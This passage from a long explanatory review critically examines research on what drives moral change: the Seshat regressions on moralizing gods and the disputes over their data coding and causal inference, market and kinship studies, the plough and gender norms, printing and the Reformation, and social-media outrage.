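| Hot, dry environment | 0.037 | 0.232 |
| Warm, wet, predictable environment | 0.030 | 0.064 |
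| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Cavalry and farm productivity have the strongest associations with later MSP, followed by military technology. The squared term for farm productivity is negative, which suggests that the effect of farming is greatest at moderate yields, but this term and the two environmental terms are statistically weak.

The table omits complexity because including it did not improve the predictions enough. In less successful models that included it, its coefficient was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

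The researchers then reversed the question and predicted complexity from MSP. The coefficient for MSP was −0.038, with a standard error of 0.021, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.08 to 0. Cavalry had a coefficient of 0.073 and military technology 0.065. If the data and the model are sound, MSP did little or nothing to make societies more complex. The result was also not significant when the researchers replaced the full score with the first appearance of any of the seven features, a useful check because it dates the start of MSP centuries earlier.

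### What follows if neither caused the other

The Seshat analysis found no effect of scale itself on moral codes, so it does not support the claim that societies develop new moralities because they grow larger. If the results are right, a kingdom that doubled in size while its warfare and farming stayed the same would be no more likely to adopt a punishing god.

Turchin and colleagues do not always keep to this conclusion. In their reply to commentators, they suggest that mounted warfare helped spread MSP and that both then contributed to further growth in complexity. Their regression supports the second claim for warfare but not for MSP.

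There are two reasons for caution about the finding that complexity had no effect. The first is that complexity may have affected beliefs through warfare. Suppose growth allows a kingdom to keep thousands of horses, its wars become deadlier, and its people then turn to a god who punishes deserters. Growth would have changed their beliefs, but a regression that already includes cavalry would give complexity a coefficient near zero. The researchers call the link between complexity and MSP spurious, which assumes that cavalry was not largely a result of complexity.

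The other reason is that the complexity score combines population and territory with government, writing, record-keeping and money. If written records changed moral norms but a larger territory did not, the combined score could hide the effect. We can therefore learn little from the regression about whether any particular coordination technology changed moral codes.

### How much of the fit is inertia

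The preferred model explains 92 percent of the variation in MSP scores, but much of that comes from the previous century's score. Without past MSP scores, the model explains 75 percent.

That comparison understates how strongly MSP depends on its own past, because the other predictors are partly proxies for past belief. A region with cavalry this century probably had both cavalry and a moralizing religion last century. When the model includes past MSP, the coefficients fall from 0.51 to 0.10 for farm productivity and from 0.34 to 0.05 for military technology.

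Small effects can still add up in a slow process. Suppose cavalry adds 0.10 to a society's score each century, and 60 percent of any gain carries over to the next century. The total gain is 0.10 after one century, 0.16 after two and about 0.20 after three, and it approaches 0.25.

Because of inertia, a society's present religion is the best single predictor of its religion a century from now. Inertia also makes the 92 percent figure less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would be right in most centuries while missing every conversion. A high R² in data like these is therefore weak evidence that the model could have predicted when a new religion would take over.

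Some of the inertia probably comes from how the data were coded. When a coder applies one judgement about a region's religion to thirty centuries, each century's score matches the one before it, even if beliefs changed.

### Cavalry, iron and rival explanations

Other Seshat research also points to war and farming as causes of complexity. A 2022 study in *Science Advances* used more than a hundred variables on 373 societies from between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Turchin says in *Big Gods and Big Societies* that the study tested 17 hypotheses from five classes of theory. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat Project Helps to Single Out Those Theories on Socio-Political Evolution*, the best explanation was a combination of rising farm productivity and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. After each major innovation, the largest societies grew rapidly and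 then levelled off until the next.

*Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* describes how this might have worked. Around 1000 BCE, nomads on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to fight effectively on horseback with short, powerful bows. Farming states that could not get enough horses had to raise much larger armies of foot soldiers. States that failed risked destruction, so the survivors tended to be large and to have institutions, including moralizing religions, that kept their people united.

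The account is plausible for growth in size, but the researchers concede that there is little direct evidence that militarization leads people to believe in MSP in particular. They add that the real cause might be some other process that accompanied warfare.

Trade is an obvious candidate for a common cause of cavalry and moralizing religion, and the researchers list it among the causes they have not yet tested. Suppose a region joins a trade network in one century, merchants bring war horses in the next, and missionaries follow the same roads a century later. If this happened in many regions, cavalry would reliably predict moralizing religion a hundred years ahead without having any effect on it. The neighbour term should account for some of this, but it measures only distance, and a religion may reach a port thousands of kilometres away before it reaches the next valley. The preferred model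 includes neither the neighbour term nor the language term, which is surprising given how far a few religions have spread.

Egypt complicates the cavalry theory because it had a highly moralizing religion in the third millennium BCE, long before it faced cavalry in war. In the Americas, Seshat's experts judged MSP minimal or absent in five of seven indigenous religions and disagreed about the other two. The cavalry theory would predict little MSP there, since these societies had no horses. But they were also cut off from the religions of Europe and Asia, and most left few texts, so the same pattern would appear even if cavalry had no effect.

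The companion paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, is a corrected and extended version of the retracted letter. It again finds that the largest increases in complexity came before big gods, and that these gods did not contribute to the growth. It describes the combined evidence as "compellingly convergent". But the two papers share a database, a method and many authors, so the second adds little independent support, and an error in the coding of the religious data would affect both.

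### Inferring that a belief was absent

The 2019 analysis converted unknown values to absences, a step the paper did not report. The revised data label many of these values as inferred absences. When good evidence shows that a society lacked a belief at one date, the coders generally assume that it also lacked the belief earlier, back to the most recent conquest, migration or close contact with another culture.

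The reasoning has some support in Seshat's data, which suggest that societies seldom lose MSP once they have it. If so, a society without it in 500 BCE probably did not have it in 700 BCE either. But the evidence that losses are rare comes from the same data, which would not record a belief that people gave up before anyone could write it down.

Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) reject the approach in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, arguing that problems at every step, from the data to the reporting, make it impossible to test the hypothesis. One complaint, which Turchin and colleagues quote in their reply, is that Seshat replaced most of its missing values with inferred absences that have no basis in historical, ethnographic or archaeological records.

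Turchin and colleagues answer that they published a written reason for every code, in over 400 pages of narratives and tables. They also marked some values as unknown, such as those for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta. So the charge that the codes have no basis is wrong, but some of the reasons are weak.

For example, the coders inferred that moral concern was not primary in the Paris Basin from 3200 to 27 BCE. They reasoned that no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe had such a concern, and that earlier beliefs were probably similar. This is a reasonable guess about the Gauls whom Caesar fought. It is much weaker for villagers three thousand years earlier, yet the regression uses it for more than thirty centuries. The coders also inferred from indirect evidence that other features were present. They credited the same villagers with a belief that the gods punish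 individual oath-breakers, because similar oath formulas occur in many Indo-European languages.

Religions that were recorded at length can be hard to code too. The tables in Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment* code the belief that punishment is certain as emerging gradually in Latium, the region around Rome, from 264 BCE to 394 CE. The evidence includes a comedy by Plautus and Virgil's *Aeneid*, but a playwright may show the gods punishing a villain even if his audience doesn't expect them to punish real people.

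The critics also claimed that Seshat had no written record of moralistic gods in any small-scale society before the age of ethnography. Turchin and colleagues respond with eight places where they coded some MSP as present or inferred present, including Latium from 3600 BCE, Iceland from 930 CE and Hawaii from 1000 CE. These cases show that the team does not assume small societies lacked MSP. But nobody in Latium could write in 3600 BCE, so the cases don't fully answer the claim about written records.

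Turchin and colleagues call religions that developed within a single culture "primary religions", as opposed to those founded on a revelation. Their experts found no MSP in nine of these religions, limited MSP in sixteen and high MSP in two, so two thirds of the religions they could judge had at least some. Swanson's ethnographic sample gave almost exactly the same share. The two samples are not equivalent, since Seshat's primary religions include those of Greece and Mesopotamia. Still, the new codes are far more believable than the 2019 regression, which implied that only about 2 percent of less complex societies had moralizing gods.

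Limited MSP is also easy to miss. Purzycki and colleagues looked closely at interviews with Hadza foragers and found that two Hadza deities were interested in morality. They found no evidence that direct contact with missionaries explained this. A coder relying on a brief older description of a similar people might have recorded MSP as absent.

As a check, the Seshat team treated the backward inferences as unknown, dropped those rows and reran the regression. The main results were the same. This is the team's best answer to the complaint about inferred absences, but it can't remove forward bias. The remaining rows come mostly from later and better documented societies, and dropping a century without records doesn't show when a belief began.

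### Can time order reveal causes?

The rest of the dispute concerns what any regression can show about causes. Lightner and colleagues argue that data and regression coefficients cannot establish the direction of causation by themselves. A researcher must first state assumptions about what affects what, usually with a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

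Turchin replies that this is true of data from a single moment, but that Seshat follows societies through time. His approach comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the economist Clive Granger. Under this approach, X counts as a cause of Y if past values of X and Y together predict Y better than past values of Y alone. If Y regularly changes before X, X cannot have caused the change. Turchin adds that DAGs leave out time and so cannot represent two things that cause each other, as when growth strengthens a religion that then promotes further growth.

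He is wrong about that limit. As Michael Weissman pointed out in a comment on Turchin's post, researchers can treat each century's value as a separate variable. An arrow can then run from population in 300 BCE to belief in 200 BCE, and another from belief in 200 BCE to population in 100 BCE, without forming a loop. Drawing a dynamic regression this way makes its assumptions easier to see. For example, the diagram for the Seshat regression would not have arrows from trade to both cavalry and religion.

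Turchin is right that dates can rule out some explanations. But this requires accurate dates for both the growth of states and belief, and the dates for belief are the weakest part of the data. Dates can also rule out a cause more easily than they can confirm one, as the example of merchants and missionaries shows. The evidence that warfare produced MSP is therefore weaker than the evidence that fully moralizing religion did not start the growth of states.

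Lightner and colleagues supported their argument with a simulation in which writing affected how much information was missing, and missing information affected the recorded values of both complexity and moral gods. Two variables that share an influence can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Turchin and colleagues called the simulation nonsense for three reasons: in it, writing increased the amount of missing information instead of reducing it, missing information raised the recorded values instead of deleting them, and there was no time dimension.

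The complaint about writing depends on how a variable is labeled. If "missingness" were renamed "quality of records", the numbers would stay the same, but writing would be described as improving the records, and better records as raising the recorded values. Weissman also made this point, and argued that the critics were mainly concerned that a record's chance of surviving depends on the things under study.

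The complaint about deletion is stronger, because a lost record normally leaves a gap rather than a lower score. But if a coder fills the gap with an inferred absence, the score is lower, so the quality of the records affects it much as in the simulation.

The missing time dimension is the most serious flaw. A simulation without time can show that poor records create false correlations, but not how often they would lead a regression with time lags to identify the wrong causes. A fair test would create artificial histories with known causes, delete and backdate records as might have happened in real history, fill the gaps by Seshat's rules, and run the same regression. If the regression usually identified the true causes, the critics would have to abandon much of their argument.

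Both sides have claimed too much. Turchin wrote that the results amount to a "decisive rejection" of the Big Gods theory "in all its variants". The formal reply by Turchin and colleagues concludes more mildly that the hypothesis is "not supported" in any form proposed so far, and that the original version has become much less plausible. "Not supported" is the fairer description. The critics also go too far when they claim that the data cannot test the hypothesis at all, because the timing of fully moralizing religions counts against some versions of it.

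### Affluence, self-discipline and invention

Other commentators mostly accepted the main findings but questioned what the researchers had measured. Kaše and Glomb doubted that crop yields are a good measure of affluence, which Baumard and colleagues had proposed as the cause of moralizing religion. When fields produce more grain, the village may grow until each family eats as little as before, or the landlord may take the surplus. Turchin and colleagues agreed that house sizes and other archaeological evidence would be better measures. The finding on farm productivity therefore does not settle whether prosperity makes people more moralistic.

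Fitouchi and colleagues wanted a measure of puritanism, the religious concern with self-discipline, including control over thoughts and desires. A puritanical god may condemn drunkenness because drunk people are more likely to fight. Turchin and colleagues replied that there is little evidence that such discipline makes large groups more cooperative, and that the Stoics prized self-control but hardly mentioned supernatural punishment. The reply is fair with respect to the Big Gods hypothesis, but a historian of moral norms would still want to know when drinking or lust became a sin, and the MSP score does not record that.

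Alan Strathern, a historian of religion, suggested that complexity may matter for inventing a moralizing religion but not for adopting one. Perhaps only a large, literate society could have produced Buddhism, while people in societies of any size could convert to it. Seshat contains far more conversions than inventions, so the average result would mainly describe conversions. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not resolve this question. The question matters for forecasts because the causes of a new moral code may differ from the causes of its spread.

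### Work since 2022

The argument over causes has since moved beyond religion. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report in their review that critics of Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* argued in 2026 that patterns across many societies do not by themselves demonstrate a causal mechanism. The field is also concentrated, with Turchin an author of about 35 percent of the works they reviewed. A study by an independent team that coded its own data would add more evidence than another Seshat paper that reached the same conclusion.

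*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) separates Seshat's data on social scale, measured by population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, from "computation", its term for 38 variables on government, infrastructure and information. Researchers could use this division to test whether courts, writing and postal services predict changes in MSP when population stays the same. They would first have to remove sacred texts, religious literature and professional priesthoods from the computation measure, because otherwise the test would partly use one measure of religion to predict another.

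## Community size, markets and kinship as causes of moral change

The Seshat regressions showed no effect of complexity on belief in punishing gods, but that belief is only one way of enforcing moral norms. Growth in scale might still change other parts of a moral code, such as how people treat strangers or whether they put family before the law. Researchers have looked for such effects in games, surveys and folktales, concentrating on community size, how much people buy and sell, and how far the extended family organises their lives.

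Population and levels of political authority don't always rise together. In the 1,121 traditional societies that *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* covers, average population rises from about 5,000 in those with no authority above the local community to about 1.6 million in the most complex states. But the ranges overlap so much that many societies with no such authority are larger than others with several levels of it. An effect of village size is therefore not the same as an effect of states or empires.

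### Games in fifteen populations

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) had 2,148 people from 15 populations play games for a day's local wage. The populations included Hadza foragers, Fijian villagers, Kenyan herders and wage earners in Ghana and Missouri.

In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous second player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the Third-Party Punishment Game, an onlooker has half as much money as the two players share, and can spend a fifth of their own money to fine the first player three times that amount. If the stake is $100 and the first player keeps $90, the onlooker has $50 and can pay $10 to take $30 from the first player.

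The researchers measured a community's market integration as the average share of calories that its households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. The table shows how market integration and membership of a world religion (Islam or Christianity) were associated with offers. The figures are in percentage points of the stake, with standard errors in brackets.

| Game | All food bought, compared with none | World religion, compared with local or no religion |
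|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 17 (3.5) | 6.4 (3.6) |
| Ultimatum | 9.8 (3.5) | 10.4 (2.7) |
| Third-Party Punishment | 11 (4.4) | 0.5 (3.1) |

The association with markets is large relative to the range of average offers in the Dictator Game, which was only 26 to 47 percent. The association with religion disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, because the few players outside the world religions lived in a handful of places.

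Market integration accounts for 52 percent of the variation in average Dictator Game offers across the 15 populations. But the full model, which includes other variables, explains only about 10 percent of the variation between individual players. Market integration therefore helps predict how generous a population is on average, but gives little idea of which members will be generous. The Au of Papua New Guinea were an exception, because they bought about 1 percent of their food and still made fairly high offers. The researchers added a second New Guinea population, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern.

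These offers measure how fairly people treat someone they can't identify, but not how they would treat a known foreigner or an enemy, so they are a limited measure of the scope of a moral code.

Community size had no significant association with offers in the Dictator Game or in the three games combined, but it was strongly associated with punishment. The researchers recorded the lowest offer that each person would let pass without punishment. Their model predicts that the most common answer is zero in a community of 50 people, which means accepting any offer, and half the stake in a community of 5,000, which means punishing any offer below half. Market integration had no consistent association with punishment.

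Henrich and colleagues argue that larger communities punish more because gossip fails there, so somebody has to confront the offender instead. But they also cite evidence that communities without effective punishment tend to split up when they reach about 300 people. If so, the large communities in the sample are the ones that already punished enough to stay together. Punishment would then have allowed communities to grow, and a comparison of villages at one time couldn't distinguish this from size causing punishment.

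### Tight families and the medieval Church

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, treats moral codes as packages of values, emotions and punishments that induce people to cooperate. Societies with historically close-knit extended families rely more on loyalty to the group, revenge and shame. Those with looser families rely more on rules that apply to everyone, on guilt, and on punishment by people the offence did not harm. Both kinds of society condemn a trader who cheats a customer, but in the first the customer's brothers might take revenge, while in the second the trader might feel guilty or a bystander might punish him.

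In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues propose that the medieval Western Church loosened kinship ties in Europe. The Church banned marriage between in-laws, spiritual kin and cousins, eventually as far as sixth cousins. It opposed polygamy, arranged marriage and legal adoption, and often required newlyweds to set up their own household. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families. People who could not marry within the clan or rely on it had to deal with outsiders, and the researchers argue that this made them more trusting of strangers and less obedient to elders.

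They tested the theory with 24 measures, comparing countries, regions within Europe, and the adult children of immigrants living in the same European countries. Many concern scope. One counts the unpaid parking tickets that United Nations diplomats collected in New York while they were immune from fines. Another compares people's trust in family and neighbours with their trust in foreigners. A few measures concern the ranking of values, such as whether people would lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian. Others, such as creativity, are not about moral norms.

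Five hundred more years under the Western Church was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on four of the national measures, including trust in outsiders. Years under the Eastern Church, which never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, were not associated with these measures once the researchers controlled for geography. In a separate comparison of countries, 33 of 34 correlations with kinship had the predicted sign, and 29 were statistically significant. The correlation for the courtroom question was among those that were not significant, in a small sample of mostly European countries.

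The count of 33 out of 34 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlations reuse many of the same countries and rely on related measures. One real difference between northern Europe and the Middle East could produce most of the correlations.

This history also does not support the idea that moral concern simply widens as societies grow. Schulz and colleagues argue that farming favoured tighter kinship because clans could unite more people to defend land. On their account, an early increase in scale strengthened obedience and loyalty to the group. Later religions with large followings adopted opposite marriage rules. Zoroastrians in Persia encouraged marriage between cousins, which the Church forbade.

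### Markets in folktales

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for a link between markets and morals in the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial groups. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued which of 2,564 story elements appear in each group's stories. Enke measured the importance of markets by the share of 30 concepts, such as "trade" and "profit", that appear in a group's stories. He measured moral universalism, which mainly concerns scope, by how often concepts such as "justice" and "tolerance" appear compared with "family", "homeland" and "obedience".

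A difference of one standard deviation in the importance of markets was associated with a difference of 0.40 in universalism. The link is statistically significant but modest, since markets account for about 5 percent of the variation in universalism that remains after controlling for continent and the number of stories recorded.

The association hardly changed when Enke controlled for community size, which suggests that trade matters more to universalism than size does. He also found that stories with more concepts related to education, or to legal and political institutions, contained relatively fewer universalist concepts. If this holds for real societies, legal institutions and markets may have opposite effects on universalism.

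Counting words is a crude way to measure morals. A tale in which honesty makes a merchant rich may get the same score as one in which it ruins him, a limitation Enke acknowledges. He checked his moral measures partly by showing that they correlate with belief in a moralizing high god in the Ethnographic Atlas, but this is weak support because the Atlas records such beliefs poorly.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

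*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers searched ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to limit how many were closely related, and read 3,460 paragraphs. They found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable.

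| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Unfavourable judgements | Societies with a favourable judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

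The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired people who dared to steal openly, but seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

This evidence about the content of moral rules counts strongly against the idea that any of these behaviours is considered good in some societies and wicked in others. It is weaker evidence that all 60 societies share all seven rules, because the median society had evidence for only five. Some of the gaps reflect thin descriptions, since Curry and colleagues found more of the rules in societies described in more paragraphs. The method also favoured positive results, because it counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval.

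In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation. People also have strong moral views about sex and how the dead are treated, and he doubts that a theory of cooperation can explain them. The seven rules could therefore stay the same everywhere while norms about sex or burial changed greatly.

### How content can stay the same while scope changes

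Curry and colleagues' instructions for coding respect for property include not stealing "from your group at least". A herding people who condemn stealing a clansman's cow but admire raids on the next valley would count as respecting property, and so would their grandchildren if they came to condemn the raids too.

The finding that 60 societies approve of the same behaviours is therefore compatible with the finding that people in market societies treat strangers more fairly. Some of the approved behaviours favour insiders, such as siding with one's family in a dispute and avenging a relative's death.

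The ranking of values can change as well. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies ranked family above the wider group and others the reverse, but their data did not let them measure this. They suggest that judgements about fairness were rare because people in these societies dealt mostly with relatives, group members and superiors, and less with anonymous equals. If that is right, growing trade should give fairness more weight without adding any new rule. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often people deal with strangers, and do so independently of measuring their values. Otherwise they could explain any ranking after the fact by inventing a suitable problem of cooperation.

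### Did markets and kinship cause the differences?

These researchers compared places that already differed, rather than following a society while its markets grew or its family ties loosened. Causation could therefore run the other way, since a village may have attracted traders because its people were honest. Henrich and colleagues expect that markets and fairness influenced each other. They did not control for each community separately, because norms differ mainly between communities and such controls would remove the differences they wanted to explain. That is a good reason, but it means that any other difference between the communities could explain the result.

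A study in Greenland dealt with part of this problem by comparing people within the same villages. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) reports that the researchers gave 543 people in 13 villages a chance to break rules. People who took part in the market treated co-villagers and anonymous others alike, while the rest behaved more morally towards co-villagers. A feature of the whole village, such as its church, can't explain this difference. But people who were already at ease with strangers may have been more willing to take up market work. The researchers controlled for childhood background, kinship and other factors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

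The Greenland result also complicates the explanation that Henrich and colleagues prefer. If markets affected behaviour only through a norm shared by the whole village, neighbours should behave alike whether or not they trade. The difference between them suggests that personal experience of trade matters too, or that different kinds of people choose to trade.

Enke tried to separate cause from effect with instrumental variables, in this case factors that make markets more likely but should not affect morals in any other way. He used distance to old trade routes and the variety of the local environment, since people who live where forest meets grassland have different goods to exchange. With these instruments, the estimated effect on universalism was 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations, three to four times the estimate without them.

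Errors in measuring markets could explain the gap, because they pull ordinary estimates towards zero. But the instruments may also affect morals in ways other than through markets. Enke's measure of trade routes follows a study of how trade and geography helped spread Islam. If preachers travelled with merchants, groups near trade routes were exposed to new religions as well as to trade. Enke notes that the two instruments give similar results, but this doesn't rule out the problem if both work by attracting merchants and therefore preachers. When he compared only groups within the same modern country, the effect on trust was no longer distinguishable from zero. He reasonably calls the causal evidence tentative.

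Galton's problem affects all of these comparisons. Schulz and colleagues used Conley standard errors, which widen the margin of error to allow for similarity between nearby or related countries. Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent. When Claessens and colleagues tested these remedies on simulated nations with strong spatial clustering, they still found false links in more than 40 percent of runs with Conley standard errors and in 35 percent with continent controls. Neither remedy reduced false links much when nations were similar because of shared ancestry.

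Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations between nations, using models that account for how close the nations are to each other and how closely related their languages are. Six of the 12 were no longer distinguishable from zero, including two of the six about cultural values. The researchers mostly tested the simplest version of each correlation, so they do not claim to have refuted the original studies.

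The problem is serious for the theory about the Church, because the countries with the longest exposure to the Western Church are neighbors in Europe and share much else from their past, including Roman law and Latin learning. The comparisons within Europe help because they hold national institutions constant. The immigrant comparison helps less with shared history, since the child of Italian parents may inherit any part of Italian culture, not only the effects of medieval marriage law. Schulz and colleagues concede that the causal links are hard to establish beyond doubt without a decisive natural experiment.

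Enke's folklore study handles Galton's problem better. Bromham and colleagues explain that pairs of cultures can serve as independent comparisons if the two cultures in each pair are more closely related to each other than to any other culture in the study. Enke compared groups living less than 100 kilometres apart, and markets still predicted universalism. He chose the pairs by distance rather than descent, so his method doesn't fully match the one Bromham and colleagues describe, but neighbours usually share more history than countries on the same continent.

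Researchers measure universalism in surveys by asking people to divide a hypothetical sum between, for example, a friend and a stranger. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne argue in *How to properly measure moral universalism* (2026) that differences in wealth, purchasing power and social status distort the answers. A surgeon whose friends are all surgeons may give most of the money to the stranger because the stranger probably needs it more. People in market towns are often richer, so they could look more universalist for this reason alone. The criticism does not affect the evidence from folktales, or from games in which players divided money between themselves and someone anonymous.

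Researchers' explanations of why markets and kinship would matter go somewhat beyond their evidence. In a review of this research, Enke describes an emerging consensus that differences in universalism are partly functional, that is, that each society's morals suit the way it produces things. He acknowledges that his folklore study could not test this. The models of punishment give some reason to doubt it, because useless rules can also be stable in them.

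### How consistent is the direction?

These studies compare societies at one point in time, so they can show how consistently moral differences between societies run in the same direction, but not how often a society's morals moved in that direction as it grew. The consistency varies across parts of the moral code.

The evidence is most consistent on the content of moral norms, where it points to no change. Curry and colleagues found no society among the 60 that generally condemned any of the seven behaviours.

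In the 15 populations, the Greenland villages and the folklore, groups that trade more tend to treat strangers more fairly or hold more universalist values, though there are exceptions, as in New Guinea. The folklore result held when any one region of the world was excluded. No matching pattern appears for community size. According to Schulz and colleagues, kinship ties tightened with farming and later loosened in Europe.

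For enforcement, the evidence that larger communities punish more comes mainly from games that Henrich and colleagues ran in communities of 20 to 4,600 people. The evidence on ranking is too limited to establish a common direction. The most direct measure of ranking is the question about lying in court for a friend, and researchers had answers from only 43 countries.

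## Coordination technology and moral change

Markets and family ties change gradually, so researchers can rarely compare a society before and after the change. The arrival of a new tool is often easier to date, and some places get it decades before others. If a tool reliably changes moral norms, then norms should shift in the same direction in the societies that adopt it, after they adopt it, and by more than in similar societies without it.

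Suppose 60 percent of people in each of two similar towns think it wrong to turn away an unannounced visitor, and only one town gets telephones. Twenty years later, the figure is 30 percent in that town and 45 percent in the other. The norm weakened by 30 points with telephones and by 15 points without them, so the best estimate of the telephone's effect is the difference, 15 points. A single pair of towns might differ for an unrelated reason, so the effect would count as reliable only if most such pairs showed it.

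### Record-keeping and the growth of states

Keeping track of what people have done and what they owe gets harder as a society grows, and institutions use writing and money to do it. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, used Seshat's data on 285 polities to find out when such tools became important. They summarised nine measures of complexity in two scores. The first rises with all nine and captures 77 percent of the variation. The second captures 6 percent and is high when a polity has advanced writing, texts and money for its size.

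As the first score rises, the average of the second falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues infer that polities at first mainly grew in population and territory, then mainly improved their writing, texts and money after passing a "Scale Threshold", and mainly grew in scale again after passing an "Information Threshold". The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the Information Threshold around 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury and Chinese script, and its dominant clan controlled much more territory.

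The order is consistent with the idea that better records allow states to grow, but Shin and colleagues did not test whether polities that gained writing then grew more than similar ones that did not. The Americas offer a possible comparison, since most societies there had little writing and stayed below the first threshold. Shin and colleagues propose instead that these societies, without animals to carry riders or heavy loads, may never have become large enough to need writing. The Inca passed the Information Threshold with a very low second score, keeping records on knotted cords, so writing was not essential for growth on that scale.

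The main results also come from inspecting graphs, and the sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs. Shin and colleagues warn that the apparent split of polities into small and large clusters is probably an artefact, caused partly by how complex each region already was when its data begin. This casts some doubt on the later Seshat analysis, which placed its threshold between two such clusters.

None of the nine measures is a moral norm. Records could affect norms by making cheats easier to identify, but the thresholds do not show that this happened. In Kansai, Buddhism arrived in the same period as the script and the treasury, which makes their effects hard to separate. Forward bias would make even a regular sequence of writing followed by moralizing religion hard to interpret.

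### The plough and women's work

Researchers have studied the plough's effect on norms unusually thoroughly, although it is a farming tool and not a coordination technology. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that the plough changed beliefs about women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so men did most of the field work in plough societies and women worked mainly at home. People came to regard this arrangement as natural.

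*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the idea by matching 7,612 languages to the ethnic groups in the Ethnographic Atlas to estimate what share of each country's present population had ancestors who used the plough. Among countries with similar incomes, climates and political histories, complete plough ancestry was associated with a female labour force participation rate 12 percentage points lower in 2000 than no plough ancestry. The share of firms with a female owner was 15 points lower, and women's share of parliamentary seats was 5 points lower. Plough ancestry accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in participation.

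The researchers also measured how many survey respondents agreed that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Across countries, agreement was 19 percentage points higher where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where no one's had. Between districts of the same country, the gap was 10 points, although this estimate was imprecise. In the same surveys, women with plough ancestry were less likely to work when countries were compared, but this difference disappeared within countries. Those surveys did not record each person's ethnicity, however. In eight countries' censuses, which did record it, women from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district.

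These are good comparisons with non-adopters, but they don't show which came first, because the Atlas seldom records when a people took up the plough. Societies that already kept women at home might have adopted it more readily. Alesina and colleagues therefore looked at how well ancestral land suited different cereals. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, although both groups produce similar yields. Land suited to the first group predicts both plough use and less equal gender norms today. Since beliefs about women can't change the soil or climate, this makes reverse causation much less likely. Growing wheat could still have affected norms in some other way, but the results were consistent after controlling for rainfall, temperature, slope and soil depth.

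The plough is therefore fairly strong evidence that a tool can change the content of a norm. This does not conflict with Curry and colleagues' seven rules, because none of them concerns whether women should work outside the home.

### Printing and the Reformation

Printing presses spread through European cities in the second half of the fifteenth century, before the Protestant Reformation began in 1517. No city was yet Protestant, so cities with and without a press started from the same position. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

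Printers preferred some cities, and those cities might have turned Protestant even without a press. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed his press, as an instrumental variable. But being near Mainz may have affected a city's religion in other ways, because cities in the region had close political and commercial ties.

The study meets the conditions on timing and comparison better than the others here, but it can't show that the effect has a consistent direction. Galton's problem also applies, since all the cities took part in one religious upheaval and are closer to one case than to hundreds. We can't tell from these cities whether presses elsewhere would have favoured reformers or the established church. A city's official religion is also only a rough guide to its residents' views of right and wrong.

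### Social media and moral outrage

Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with a wish to blame or punish someone for it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. They trained a program to recognise outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half had tweeted about the disputed confirmation of the Supreme Court judge Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger dragged off a plane.

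The researchers compared each user's outrage on one day with the feedback their outrage had received the day before. They controlled for how much the person tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback on outrage doubled, outrage the next day rose by 2 to 3 percent. Effects this small could add up over years, but the response was weaker in people who had been tweeting longer.

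Two experiments, with 120 people each, provide better evidence of cause and effect. Participants read 12 tweets from a simulated network and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Those who had read mostly outraged tweets were more likely to start with an outraged one. When outrage earned more likes, participants chose it more often over the 30 rounds, whether or not they had read mostly outraged tweets beforehand.

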